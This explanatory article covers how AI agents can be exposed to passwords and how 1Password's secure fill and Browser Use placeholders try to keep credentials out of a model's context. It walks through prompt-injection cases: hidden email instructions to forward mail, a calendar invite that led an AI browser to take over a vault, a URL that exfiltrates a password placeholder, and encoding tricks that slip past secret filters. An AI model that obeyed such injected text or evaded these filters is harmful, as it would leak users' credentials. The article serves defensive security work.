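# Protecting passwords from AI agents: secure sign-in and secrets in readable content

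## What an agent reads and what it needs to sign in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by operating a web browser or searching a mailbox. People use agents to change bookings, sort mail and pull figures out of online accounts, and much of that work requires signing in. Typing the password into the chat is the simplest way to sign an agent in, but also the least safe. Since 2025, password managers and AI companies have offered an alternative in which separate software enters the password while the model cannot see the field. These products protect the sign-in itself, but a password manager has no control over any copy of the password in an old email, or any sign-in code that a website sends to a mailbox the agent has permission to search.

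### How an agent takes in pages, mail and files

A language model works only from its context, which is the text and images it receives at a given moment: the user's request, the conversation so far, and whatever the surrounding software has fetched. When the model requests an action, such as opening a page or searching for a message, that software carries it out and adds the result to the context. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that whatever tools return goes directly into the model's context. So unless a developer adds a filter, a model can read any password a tool fetches.

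Browser agents read a page in more than one way. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, needs one permission to read the text of web pages and another to click, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Some agents also receive a page's accessibility tree, the outline of headings, buttons and form fields that browsers build for screen readers. Page text can include lines far below the visible part of the page, or white text on a white background that a person wouldn't notice. A screenshot includes pictures and anything else in view, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. A password field normally shows dots, but many sites have a button that reveals the characters, and a screenshot taken while they are visible contains the password.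 *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's identity guidelines, recommends such a button so that people can check their typing.

An agent can read mail without a browser by using a connector, which links it directly to another service, usually with an access token instead of a password. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes connectors that let Claude search and send email and work with documents, and ChatGPT has similar apps for Gmail, Google Drive and Outlook. Connectors tend to fetch parts of an archive rather than all of it. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT workspaces for organisations, the model processes the snippets that a search retrieves, without an upload of the full file, and the snippets then count as chat input under the workspace's retention settings. Anthropic says that Claude searches mail only when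 a request calls for it and retrieves the minimum it needs to answer. These limits, as the companies describe them, reduce how much mail enters the context, but a short snippet can still contain a password or a six-digit code. Claude's Gmail connector cannot see images embedded in emails, so a code that appears only in such an image would stay out of the context.

Files that a user uploads also enter the context, and material that the agent has kept from earlier tasks may too. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT's Memory setting is on, eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalise the assistant. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that relevant memories may go to a connected app when permitted. A detail that an agent reads while sorting mail could in principle appear in an unrelated task weeks later.

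### The kinds of credential

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is making a request. Most credentials are secret strings of characters that give access to anyone who knows them, including someone who finds one in an email or chat. The table shows whether each common kind could appear in a message and how long a stray copy would keep working. The limits in minutes come from NIST, whose guidelines bind US federal agencies; commercial sites set their own.

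| Credential | What it is | Could it stand in a message? | How long a copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A string that the user chooses or a password manager generates | Yes | Until somebody changes it |
| App-generated code | A short code that an authenticator app computes | Yes, if someone copies it there | One use; a clock-based code changes at least every two minutes |
| Emailed or texted code | A short code that the site sends at sign-in | Yes, it arrives in one | One use; ten minutes for a texted code |
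| Reset link | A web address that lets its holder set a new password | Yes, it arrives in one | Until use or expiry |
| Session cookie | A string that the browser stores after sign-in and sends with each request | Possible, but unusual | Until sign-out or time-out |
| Access token | A string that lets one application use another service for a user | Possible, mainly in developers' files and logs | Until expiry or revocation |
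| API key | A string with which a program identifies itself to a service | Yes, developers paste them into chats and files | Usually until its owner revokes it |
| Passkey | A pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private | The private key normally never does | Each signature answers a single challenge |

Passwords tend to keep working long after people put them in messages. NIST defines a password as a secret that the user memorises or records. It forbids sites to require routine changes and says they should force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. A password in a five-year-old email may therefore still open the account.

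App-generated codes expire within minutes, but they are computed from a long-lived key called the seed. The app and the website each hold a copy of the seed and combine it with the current time to produce the same digits. The seed is also a string, which sites usually show as a square barcode or as text when the user sets up the app. Anyone who finds a screenshot of that page can keep producing valid codes. Recovery codes, which sites provide in case a user loses the phone, work only once each, but they may sit unused in a document for years.

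When a site sends a sign-in code over a second channel, the user types it back to show control of that channel. NIST allows these codes to be sent by text message, with restrictions, but not by email. The email ban does not cover recovery codes, and many commercial sites email sign-in codes anyway. NIST also treats two channels on one device as separate only if the device leaks nothing from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that can search the mailbox and operate the browser has access to both channels, so one readable inbox can give it a way into other accounts. Password reset links raise the same problem and do not require the old password.

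An agent can usually work in a signed-in account without reading the cookie or token that gives it access. After a site accepts a password, it opens a session, a signed-in state that the browser maintains with a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* recommends that the cookie hold only an opaque string and that scripts on the page have no access to it, so a browser agent has little occasion to read it. The developer Flavio Copes points out in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* that an agent in a logged-in browser uses the sessions already there, so a malicious page could steer it into any open account. With a connector, the user consents once to a defined scope, separate software can hold the access token, and the user can revoke the token without changing a password. The user may forget to revoke it, though, and NIST cautions that a token may remain valid long after the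 user has left the application.

Unlike with other credentials, the website never receives the secret part of a passkey. *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the exchange. At registration, an authenticator, which may be a phone, a password manager or a hardware key, creates a pair of keys, and the website stores the public one. At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, the authenticator signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. The authenticator responds only to the website for which it made the passkey, so a look-alike site gets no response. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, says the service "does not see or ever store the private key."

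That leaves the user with no string to read out or paste into an email. Copies of the private key can still exist, because many authenticators synchronise passkeys through the cloud, which gives an attacker another place to try. A counterfeit or compromised authenticator could also leak its keys. Passkeys are also less practical for agents, because a person has to approve the sign-in with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, and Copes notes that the agent has to pause until that happens.

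### Exposure and disclosure

A secret is exposed when it enters a model's context, and disclosed when it reaches a person or system with no right to it. An agent that comes across a password while looking for a flight confirmation, and replies only with the departure time, has exposed the password but not disclosed it. An agent that forwards a document without opening it can disclose a password inside, even though the password never entered the model's context.

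Exposure matters mainly because it makes more copies. Copes notes that text a model has read can end up in a reply, in a log, and with the model's provider as part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's guidance, for example, Claude in Chrome saves its side-panel sessions to a history that the user can reopen on other devices, and Anthropic can keep a copy of the latest screenshot in the record of an automatic safety check. This hardly counts as disclosure, since the user chose the provider to process the conversation, but every stored copy has to stay safe for as long as the password works. Disclosure can also happen without an attacker. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may share relevant conversation content with a connected app, and an agent may quote too much of an email in a summary that the user then passes on.

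In the deliberate version, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing that targets a model instead of a person. It works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk completely.

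The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden text with instructions for an email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This attack can work even when the secret and the malicious instructions are in separate messages, as long as the agent can read both and send mail. Anthropic reports that known attack techniques succeeded against Claude in Chrome less than 0.08% of the time in its internal testing, but says new techniques may get through.

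### Ana's airline password

In an invented example, Ana keeps her airline password in a password manager. Last year she emailed the same password to her brother so he could check her in for a flight. The airline emails her a six-digit code each time she signs in. She asks an agent, which can operate her browser and search her email, to move her to an aisle seat.

At the sign-in page, the password manager asks for Ana's approval and fills in the password itself, a method called secure fill. 1Password says that in its version for Claude, the password never enters the model's context. Then the airline asks for the code. 1Password can also fill one-time codes that go with a saved login, but the airline sent this code to Ana's inbox. If the agent is allowed to read her mail, it can look for the airline's latest message, and the code enters its context as part of the task she gave it. A search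 for the airline's name may also bring up the email to her brother, which contains the full password, and the model would then read the password that secure fill had kept out of its context.

Everything here is working as designed. The protection applies to the route a password takes from the manager's vault to the sign-in form, not to the password itself. 1Password says its guarantees cover the storage, approval, delivery and filling of credentials, but not the agent's behaviour in the signed-in session. The manager has no record of the email to Ana's brother and could not withdraw it if it did. The mail connector has no list of Ana's passwords to check against the messages it returns, and giving it one would mean storing every password in another place.

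If Ana changes the password and saves the new one only in the manager, the one in the old email will no longer work. This does not protect the six-digit code, because a new one arrives at every sign-in. She could withdraw the agent's access to her mail to keep it from reading both the email and the code, but then the agent would stop at the airline's prompt until she typed the code herself. If the airline accepted a passkey in place of the password and the code, she would have had nothing to email to her brother, and some platforms let family members share a passkey directly. With a passkey, she would still have to be there to approve the agent's sign-in.

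## How 1Password fills a login for Claude without showing it the password

The secure fill in Ana's story is modelled on 1Password for Claude, a real product that 1Password released on 16 July 2026. Anthropic offers it as a beta to paying customers who run Claude's desktop app on a Mac. Cohen and Culea call the design a "zero-exposure architecture" in *1Password for Claude* (2026), and 1Password's security page describes the steps. Most steps rely on cryptography or on fixed rules in 1Password's software, but one relies on the user's attention and another on Anthropic's software stopping when it should.

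1Password's desktop app opens the vault and asks the user for permission, and its browser extension enters the login in the page. Claude's desktop app and browser extension can request a login and receive a success or failure result, but never the password.

### Pairing and session keys

Before Claude can request a login, the user has to pair the Claude and 1Password desktop apps. 1Password first uses macOS to check which program is making the request. macOS can verify the cryptographic signature that a publisher adds to its software, so a malicious program can't pass this check just by calling itself Claude. 1Password requires a valid signature, a signing identity on its list of trusted partners, and proof that the program comes from Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. It then shows the user a prompt that names the application and the 1Password account it is asking to use. Once the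 user confirms, 1Password saves the pairing for that account.

Pairing lets Claude ask for logins but doesn't release any. Each time Claude starts an agent session (one run of work), its app gives 1Password an identifier for that session. 1Password issues cryptographic keys for the identifier, and every later request must include proof that the sender holds them. 1Password assumes that some other browser extensions will try to send messages to its extension, so it rejects any message that lacks this proof.

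The keys also separate Claude's tasks from each other. Suppose the user approves a bank login for one task while a second Claude session is reading restaurant reviews. The second session can't use the bank login, even if a review contains malicious instructions to do so.

### The request and the user's approval

When Claude reaches a sign-in page, it describes what it wants to do, such as sign in to example.com, and may add a short reason. Agents in some developer toolkits write a placeholder for the password, but Claude doesn't. 1Password treats everything in the request as an untrusted claim, since a malicious page could have steered Claude into making it. 1Password uses the request only to look up matching logins and to show the user its contents as plain text. An attacker who controlled the wording therefore couldn't use it to release a password or draw a fake 1Password button, but could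 still supply a plausible false reason, which the user would have to notice.

The prompt appears in 1Password's desktop app, with the matching logins already selected. The user can choose a different login, add others or refuse. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says that the user confirms the choice with biometrics, which an agent can't supply by clicking a button. Approval releases only the selected items, and only to the agent session that requested them.

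1Password says that there are no standing approvals and that the next request brings another prompt, but also that released items stay available until the agent session ends. It is unclear from its security page whether Claude needs a new approval to sign in again with a login the user has already released to that session. This hardly matters for a short errand, but in a long session Claude could sign in to the same account twice, hours apart.

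Someone who approves several logins a day may stop reading the approval prompts if the correct login is already selected each time. Anthropic tells users to check every prompt, but the design doesn't rely on that alone, because 1Password separately checks the website before it fills anything.

### What reaches the browser, and what reaches Claude

After approval, 1Password's desktop app sends the login to 1Password's extension through a relay on the same Mac. The app and extension verify each other's identity and encrypt the traffic with a protocol based on Noise, a framework for building secure channels. The relay can't read or alter the messages it passes along. This protects the login from other software that might be listening to traffic on the Mac. 1Password says the secret values never pass through its own servers or Anthropic's.

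The extension keeps the approved items in memory and never writes them to disk. It encrypts them with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering, using keys it derives from that agent session's secrets. It deletes the items when the agent signals that its task is complete or when the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. The time limit is there because an agent might crash or keep working indefinitely without sending the signal. A user who wants access to end sooner can close the browser when the task is done. 1Password also records each release in the account's item usage history, where the user can look it up.

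Claude can list the items the user approved, but it sees only each item's title, username or email address, and saved websites. Every other response it receives reports only success or failure. 1Password likens this information to the suggestions its extension normally shows under a login field.

The details may still be sensitive. An email address is often half of a login, and users can type anything into the title. Someone who has put a PIN or password hint there would expose it to Claude by approving the item.

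### Why a lookalike site gets nothing

1Password fills an item only on a page that matches the websites saved with that item. In a 2025 advisory on its browser extension, 1Password explains that the match depends by default on the site's main domain. A login saved for auth.example.com can also fill on example.com and support.example.com, but not on an address outside that domain.

Suppose an attacker makes an exact copy of the example.com sign-in page, hosts it at example-signin.com and lures Claude there. Claude might take the page for the real one, and a user who trusts Claude's description might approve the request. The fill would still fail, because the extension compares addresses rather than appearances, and the attacker can't publish a page under example.com without controlling some part of that domain. The website match is one of the stronger steps in the design because it works even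 when both Claude and the user are fooled.

The default match is fairly loose, though, so if an attacker took over an abandoned subdomain, such as an old promotional page, that page would pass. 1Password keeps a list of domains whose subdomains it treats as separate sites, and users can require an exact match for any item. No version of the check helps when the attacker has compromised the real sign-in page, because that page still matches.

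A user can also undo the protection by accident. In its setup guide for the Claude integration, 1Password tells people who don't see the right login to make sure that the website saved in the item matches the sign-in address, and to edit the item if it doesn't. This is good advice on the real site, but on a lookalike site it could lead a user to save the false address in the item, which would allow 1Password to fill the password there. When a login fails to appear on a site where it normally does, the user should first check whether it's the same site.

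### The few seconds when the password is in the page

1Password has to put the real password into the website's form. Software with access to the page may be able to read it there, even if 1Password delivered it securely and the field shows dots.

1Password fills in the login while Claude has stopped reading and tracking the page. It enters the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through before it reports back to Claude. After a successful submission, the password is gone from the page by the time Claude reads the page again. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every value it entered before it reports the failure, so Claude doesn't return to a form that still contains a password. Since 1Password submits the form itself, Claude has no reason to touch the filled fields.

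The pause is harder to verify from outside than the other steps. According to 1Password, Claude stops looking at the page during the fill, but the encryption between 1Password's programs can't enforce that. If a bug made Anthropic's extension take a screenshot or read the form during the fill, the password could enter Claude's context despite the earlier protections. Cohen and Culea also mention a check after the fill that no secrets are exposed on the page. They don't explain how it works, but it might catch a badly built site that displays the password back to the user.

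The integration can fill usernames, passwords and the one-time codes that 1Password generates from a saved seed. It can't fill passkeys or emailed codes like Ana's, and 1Password warns that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work as intended. Anthropic lists credit cards and identity details as unsupported. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, 1Password planned to add both after the launch.

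Some early users couldn't get 1Password to work with Claude. In the replies to *Give Claude access without giving up your credentials* (1P_Blake, 2026), an announcement on 1Password's community forum, several people reported in July and August that pairing failed or that the connector never appeared. One user completed the pairing, but every request then failed because the relay between the app and the extension didn't start. None of them reported an exposed password. The risk is that a frustrated user pastes the password into the chat instead.

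### Agentic Mode

Secure fill controls how Claude gets a login when it asks for one. An agent that operates the user's browser might not need to ask, because the password manager's extension may be unlocked in the same browser.

1Password had to deal with this problem before the Claude integration existed. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) describes an AI assistant that reads an email, document or calendar invitation containing an attacker's instructions. If the extension was unlocked, the assistant might be able to open 1Password.com, where the extension could sign the user in automatically. The assistant could then view or change items in the vault as the user could. The website match, which keeps a saved login from filling on the wrong site, doesn't prevent this because 1Password.com is the right site, and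 its purpose is to show users their passwords.

Researchers at the security firm Zenity had reported the problem to 1Password. The Decoder writes that they used a manipulated calendar invitation to make Perplexity's Comet browser take over a full 1Password account. 1Password responded in January 2026 by letting users switch off automatic sign-in to its website. Hall and Sen also point out that an agent can't use a locked extension or export a whole vault at once through the extension. The Decoder noted that some of 1Password's and Perplexity's fixes were optional, so users who kept the default settings remained exposed.

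Agentic Mode, released with the Claude integration in July, starts automatically when a compatible agent takes control of a tab. 1Password's extension then removes its login suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page so the agent can't click them. 1Password says the agent can use the vault only through the approval process. The mode works even if the user never set up 1Password for Claude, and it covers some other agents too. It also seems to prevent clickjacking in that tab, because a malicious page can no longer disguise 1Password's menu to trick someone into clicking it.

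This protection inconveniences the user somewhat. The setup guide says that while Claude is in control, people can't interact with the extension or use 1Password to sign in to other websites, and that they have to close Claude's tab group to regain access. The companies' documents differ slightly on how far this restriction goes. 1Password's security page describes Agentic Mode as limited to the tab that the agent controls, and Anthropic says the user can open the extension at any time to confirm that the mode is active or to cancel the task.

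More importantly, the security page's list of what Agentic Mode removes includes suggestions, save prompts and notifications, but not the automatic sign-in to 1Password.com that caused the trouble in January. The mode may well block it, but until 1Password says so explicitly, anyone who lets an agent use their browser has good reason to keep automatic sign-in off. In a separate advisory, 1Password says it improved the same sign-in mechanism after a report from the researcher Guy Fischman.

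### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password's security page ends with four risks that the design leaves in place, including a compromised computer. An attacker with administrator rights on the Mac, or who can run software as the user, can interfere with the protections. 1Password's *DEF CON 2024 Disclosure* describes an earlier example. A security team at the trading company Robinhood found that malware on a computer could impersonate the browser when connecting to 1Password's desktop app. The July design encrypts traffic between the app and the extension and makes each prove its identity, but 1Password still doesn't claim to protect a machine that an attacker controls.

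1Password also has to trust Claude's app after pairing. It checks the app's signature at the start and then relies on the app to report its agent sessions accurately. A compromised Claude app could request logins under a false session name, though the user would still have to approve each release in a prompt that names the app. This approval doesn't protect the pause during the fill. A compromised app could presumably wait for the user to approve an ordinary sign-in and then read the page during the fill.

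Once 1Password submits the form, the website and any script running on the page can read the password, including a script planted by an attacker. The same risk exists when a person types the password by hand. 1Password reduces it slightly by submitting the form immediately and clearing the fields after a failure.

The last accepted risk is the agent's behaviour after sign-in. Claude can then do anything in the account that is within whatever limits Anthropic sets. It could order the wrong item, or open a settings page that displays an API key.

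The four risks all concern a login that 1Password releases, so they don't include copies of the password outside the vault, such as the one in Ana's email to her brother.

### From a cloud browser to many agents

*Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced an earlier version of 1Password's secure fill, called Secure Agentic Autofill, on 8 October 2025. It was for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents in the cloud. It was secure on the same terms as the Claude integration, but not especially easy. Browserbase's *Set up 1Password Nightly Autofill for Director* calls for a 1Password business account and a pre-release version of 1Password that it recommends only for testing and development. Cohen and Culea write that agents had no secure and easy way to use credentials without exposing them until July 2026, nine months after Wang's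 announcement.

In March 2026, 1Password announced that Anthropic would build the same kind of sign-in into Claude, and the Mac version followed in July. On 22 October 2026, 1Password introduced 1Password for Agents, which extends the approach to assistants from several other companies.

| | Browserbase, October 2025 | Claude, July 2026 | 1Password for Agents, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | In the cloud | On the user's Mac | Varies by agent |
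| How 1Password identifies the agent | Accepts only director.ai as the pairing partner | Checks the app's signature, then issues session keys | The agent presents a digital key |
| When the user approves | At each autofill request | At each request, for one agent session | Varies by agent |
| Who could use it at launch | Early-access users | Individual, family and business customers | Individual and family customers on 1Password.com |

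1Password can't ask macOS to verify a cloud agent, because the agent runs on another company's server. In an article on agent identity, 1Password says that agents on a user's device and remote agents involve different threats and different problems in proving identity. For Browserbase's Director agent, 1Password checks that the service requesting the pairing is the agent's site, director.ai.

With Claude, the login stays on the Mac until the website receives it, whereas with Browserbase it leaves the user's computer and goes, encrypted all the way, to a copy of 1Password's extension in the remote browser. 1Password says in its documentation for the Browserbase version that the two sides exchange new keys after every fill, which protects earlier fills if someone steals a key later. The remote extension enters only the data that the form needs. Browserbase can't see a list of the user's items,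 but it may be able to tell that a matching login exists even when the user refuses the request. This leak is small, but it could reveal that someone has an account with a particular clinic or dating site.

Encryption doesn't protect the password during the fill itself, when the password is in a web page on a machine that Browserbase operates and the user can't inspect. The accepted risk of a compromised computer therefore applies to two computers, and the user controls only one of them. A short-lived browser in a well-run data centre may be safer than a neglected home computer, but the user has to rely on the provider's assurance that it is.

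1Password for Agents may cover both arrangements. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* reports that an agent identifies itself to 1Password with a unique digital key, and the user approves the login on a trusted device. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, cites 1Password's FAQ, which says that 1Password removes the values it entered once the site accepts the login, and that how often it asks for approval depends on the agent. This could be less strict than the rule for Claude, where a person approves every release. A user who connects several agents should check which ones require approval each time.

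Press accounts of the launch disagree about which products the service already supports. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred* reports that it already works with Meta's Muse, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, and Town. Mynavi News and TechRadar say that only Muse and Grok Bot would get it in the first days, with the OpenAI and Anthropic products to follow. Engadget says that agents don't receive usernames, but in the July design Claude sees the username or email address of an approved item. Either 1Password changed this for the newer service or Engadget simplified it.

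Engadget adds that the credentials can't spread beyond the user's own devices. That can be true when the browser runs on the user's computer. But Mynavi News lists Browserbase among the planned partners, and a cloud browser like Browserbase's runs on someone else's machine, so a password filled into a form there has left the user's devices.

### Outside evidence and the November breach

Nearly everything known about how secure fill works comes from 1Password and Anthropic. No independent audit of 1Password for Claude seems to be public, nor does any successful attack on it. At the launch, The Next Web wrote that its resistance to prompt injection "remains to be seen", and noted that researchers had recently tricked AI browsers, and Anthropic's own Claude extension, into leaking credentials. The findings from Zenity and Robinhood concern related parts of 1Password's software and predate the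 July design, but they make it plausible that outsiders would find faults in the newer parts too. The obvious place to look first would be the pause during the fill. An auditor could record everything Claude's extension reads during a few hundred sign-ins, including failed ones, and search the record for the passwords.

In November 2026 an attacker broke into 1Password, though not through an agent. According to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026), the attacker used an employee's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, to copy source code and push malicious code to 1Password's backend services. That code downloaded customers' names, email addresses and account details. 1Password said, "At no time were customer vault contents accessed by, or available to, the attacker."

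The claim fits the way 1Password stores vaults. ITPro's *1Password breach* quotes the company's advisory, which says that only users hold the keys to their vaults, so an attacker on 1Password's servers can't decrypt them. The Claude integration doesn't route logins through those servers either. Malicious code in the desktop app or the browser extension would be far more serious, since those programs decrypt the passwords. The attacker did reach the automated system that 1Password uses to build and release software. 1Password reports that its apps and extensions kept working normally, and it has brought in outside experts to validate the clean-up. Until they publish their findings, the only evidence for the claim about the vaults is the company's own account and the vaults' design.

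The attacker also copied tokens from invitation and account recovery emails that 1Password had sent to a small number of users. A token works only with a company sign-in or a six-digit code, which 1Password has since replaced with a ten-character code. 1Password found no evidence that anyone used the tokens to take over an account. It warned customers to expect phishing messages about invitations and account recovery, and an agent that sorts a customer's mail would read those messages too.

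## How agent toolkits use placeholders for passwords

Many developers build their own agents with a toolkit, ready-made code that connects a language model to a browser. These agents often run unattended, for example to download an invoice every night, so nobody is there to approve a sign-in. The developer therefore gives the toolkit the password in advance. To sign in, the model writes a placeholder, a name that stands for the password, and the toolkit types the real password in its place.

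The documentation for Browser Use, an open-source toolkit from a company of the same name, covers both the placeholder method and its weak points. The company released version 1.0 on 10 November 2026, and older tutorials describe a different system. Zunic (2026) explains in *browser-use 1.0.8* that the model now operates the browser by writing short pieces of Python code, which the toolkit runs. This affects how well a placeholder protects the password.

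### From the name to the password and back

Suppose a developer wants an agent to sign in to an airline's website with the password Tern/48Quay. In version 1.0, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer gives the toolkit a table of names and values, such as `airline_password` and Tern/48Quay, and may list the websites where each value belongs.
2. The toolkit replaces any of these values in the task text with its name, and tells the model which names exist.
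3. At the password field, the model writes the command `type_secret('airline_password')`.
4. If the developer listed websites for that value, the toolkit checks the address of the page that will receive the keystrokes. It types nothing if the address doesn't match.
5. The toolkit types Tern/48Quay into the field.
6. Before any text output goes back to the model, the toolkit searches it for every value in the table and puts the name in place of each match.
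7. The model carries on with the task, and steps 3 to 6 repeat as needed.

Step 6 is there because websites sometimes display what a user has typed, for example in an error message or on an account page. Browser Use also filters the agent's final answer and the results of any tools the developer adds, such as a mail search. This gives placeholders one advantage over secure fill. If Ana's airline password were in the table, the toolkit would mask the copy in the old email to her brother, which 1Password cannot do.

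A model can't adapt a value it has never seen. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, a guide to the older versions, gives the example of a date of birth, which the toolkit can type into a text field but the model can't pick from a calendar. A bank that asks for the third and seventh characters of a password would cause the same problem. For authenticator apps, version 1.0 lets the developer store the seed in the table, and the toolkit types the current six-digit code.

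In older versions, the model wrote the name inside a tag and the toolkit replaced the tag. If the name wasn't in the table, the toolkit logged a warning and left the tag unchanged, so a website could receive the tag instead of a password. After filtering, a correctly filled field could look much the same to the model as one containing the unreplaced tag. If the model tries to send the old tag to a page in version 1.0, the toolkit reports an error and types nothing.

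### What the website restriction adds

Without a website restriction, the toolkit types the password wherever the model uses the placeholder. An attacker could then collect Tern/48Quay through a copy of the airline's sign-in page, even though the model has seen only the password's placeholder name. With the restriction, the toolkit, like 1Password, doesn't enter the password on the copy because the address is wrong.

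The toolkit gets the address from the browser because an attacker's script on the page could report a false one. It also checks embedded frames, which are pages from one site displayed inside another. Browser Use's guide to the hosted version of its agent describes a shop that embeds card fields from a payment company. Permission to type a card number on the shop's site doesn't extend to the payment company's frame, so the developer has to list that company too.

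Developers who use the hosted version of Browser Use can also load the contents of a 1Password vault. Each password then works only on the websites saved with its item and any of their subdomains, because Browser Use ignores 1Password's exact-match setting. A user who chose that setting to guard against an abandoned subdomain would lose the protection.

In the older versions, a restricted password could still reach the wrong site. Pydantic, which builds the toolkit into its own agent software, explains in its guide *Browser Use* that those versions replace a placeholder in any action, including one that opens a web address. Suppose a customer review on the airline's site contained instructions for the model to open an attacker's address with the placeholder at the end. The toolkit would insert the password because the browser was still on the airline's site, and the attacker's server would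 receive it as part of the address. Pydantic advises developers to also limit which sites the browser may open. The separate typing command in version 1.0 should close this route.

### Where a filter finds Tern/48Quay

An exact-match filter finds a secret only if its characters appear unchanged, but software often rewrites text when passing it along. For instance, a slash has a special meaning in web addresses, so a browser may write it as %2F. Browser Use now searches for several rewritten forms of each secret, including web-address encoding, changes of letter case, and base64, which writes data in plain letters and digits.

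| Where the password appears | Exact match | Browser Use 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tern/48Quay in page text | Masks it | Masks it |
| Tern%2F48Quay in a web address | Misses it | Masks it |
| TERN/48QUAY in a heading | Misses it | Masks it |
| VGVybi80OFF1YXk= (base64) | Misses it | Masks it |
| "Tern/48" and "Quay" in two page elements | Misses it | Doesn't list this form |
| A picture of the password in a screenshot | Misses it | Doesn't mask it |

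A page might split the password if its designer showed the two halves in different colours. If the model's code gets the plain text of the whole line from the browser, the browser joins the halves and the filter finds a match. If the code reads the page's source code instead, the filter misses the password because formatting instructions separate the halves.

Pydantic wrote its own filter for the answers that the browsing agent returns to the main agent. It would catch Tern%2F48Quay but miss Tern%2f48Quay, which means the same thing in a web address, because the filter is case-sensitive. It doesn't cover base64 either. A developer can keep adding forms of a password to the filter, but can't be sure of having thought of them all.

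Masking short values can also hide parts of unrelated text. For example, the three-digit card code 482 also occurs inside the order number 748213. Browser Use masks values of fewer than four characters only where they stand alone, which leaves the order number readable. Pydantic masks every occurrence and warns that a very short value can garble the result.

### What a screenshot can show

Browser Use advised users of its older versions to turn off screenshots because the model might see a secret in them, and version 1.0 still doesn't filter them. The risk is mainly in fields that display what the toolkit types, such as those for membership numbers, security answers and one-time codes, because most password fields show dots until someone reveals the characters.

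The simplest remedy is to stop sending screenshots by setting `use_vision=False`. This also keeps them out of a final step after each run, in which the model judges whether the task succeeded. According to Zunic, the toolkit normally includes the last few screenshots in that step without masking anything in them. Developers can also switch off the judging step separately. Without screenshots, though, the agent may do worse on pages where the layout matters, since screenshots make it markedly better at handling those pages, according to Pydantic.

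Another remedy, which Browser Use suggests, is to sign in beforehand and give the agent a browser profile that contains the session, so that no one has to type the password during the task. The older guide told developers to reuse saved cookies rather than use placeholders for login credentials. The password then can't appear on the page, but the developer has to keep the saved cookies safe. Zunic also warns that on a shared computer, other users can attach to some of the browsers the toolkit starts and use the accounts signed in there.

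Software can also stop the model from reading the page while the password is there, as happens when 1Password fills in a password for Claude. Browserless' *Changelog/July 2026* (2026) announces a similar feature for its cloud browsers, which the company says locks the session so that nothing can take a screenshot of the password or read it back. Browser Use also works with 1Password's secure fill, but developers who connect their own agent must block page reads and screenshots themselves until 1Password reports that it has finished. In that setup, an approval lasts 30 days, far longer than in the Claude integration, and allows repeated sign-ins.

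Turning off the model's screenshots doesn't remove every copy of a password. With a cloud browser, anyone who has the link to its live view can see what the toolkit types. In a guide to a late pre-1.0 version, Browser Use tells developers to keep saved run files private because they record typed secrets as placeholders but may contain the real values in page snapshots and results.

### Code that can read the password

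The Python code that the model writes can read the passwords in the table. Browser Use states this and warns that the arrangement is not a sandbox (an enclosure that untrusted code can't escape). The passwords are in the same running program as the model's code because that program has to type them.

If the code printed Tern/48Quay, the filter would replace it with the name. But the code could first put spaces between the characters, and that form isn't on the filter's list. The model has no reason to do this in an ordinary task, but a prompt injection might give it one. For example, hidden text on a page might say that the airline needs the password spelled out to fix an error.

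The code could send the password straight to an attacker's server without showing it to the model. The website restriction wouldn't prevent this because it only applies to typing. The toolkit can also limit which sites the browser opens, but Zunic says this limit doesn't cover most network requests from the agent's own code. He calls it "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox", meaning that it works as long as the model isn't trying to get around it.

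Browser Use recommends running untrusted tasks in a container or a virtual machine, which isolates them from the developer's other files and programs. This doesn't protect the airline password, which has to be inside the container for the toolkit to type it. A firewall that lets the container connect only to the airline would help more, although an attacker might still get the agent to post the password on the airline's site.

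Placeholders therefore protect well against accidents but poorly against a model that follows an attacker's instructions. Browser Use also acknowledges that, in its hosted version, the names "do not guarantee that the agent cannot see the value". Its statements about what the filter catches are less certain, since no independent test of version 1.0 seems to be public. But the code is open, so a developer could test the filter by putting a test password on a page in a dozen forms and recording what the model receives.

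### Passwords outside the table

Even a perfect filter of this kind would mask only the values in its table. Suppose Ana's agent opens a document of household notes to find her frequent-flyer number, and the next line gives the password for her electricity account. The developer never entered that password in the table, so the filter wouldn't mask it and the model would read it. The same would happen with an API key on a settings page. The filter would also miss the airline's emailed code, because that code didn't exist when the developer made the table.

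The developer could list more of Ana's passwords so that the filter catches more, but the model's code could also reach each added password, so a successful attack could take all of them instead of one. The hosted version also limits each run to 20 values. To mask an unlisted password, software has to recognise it as a secret. An add-on described in PixieBrix's *Use with browser-use* attempts this on web pages.

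### Phi Browser's levels of access

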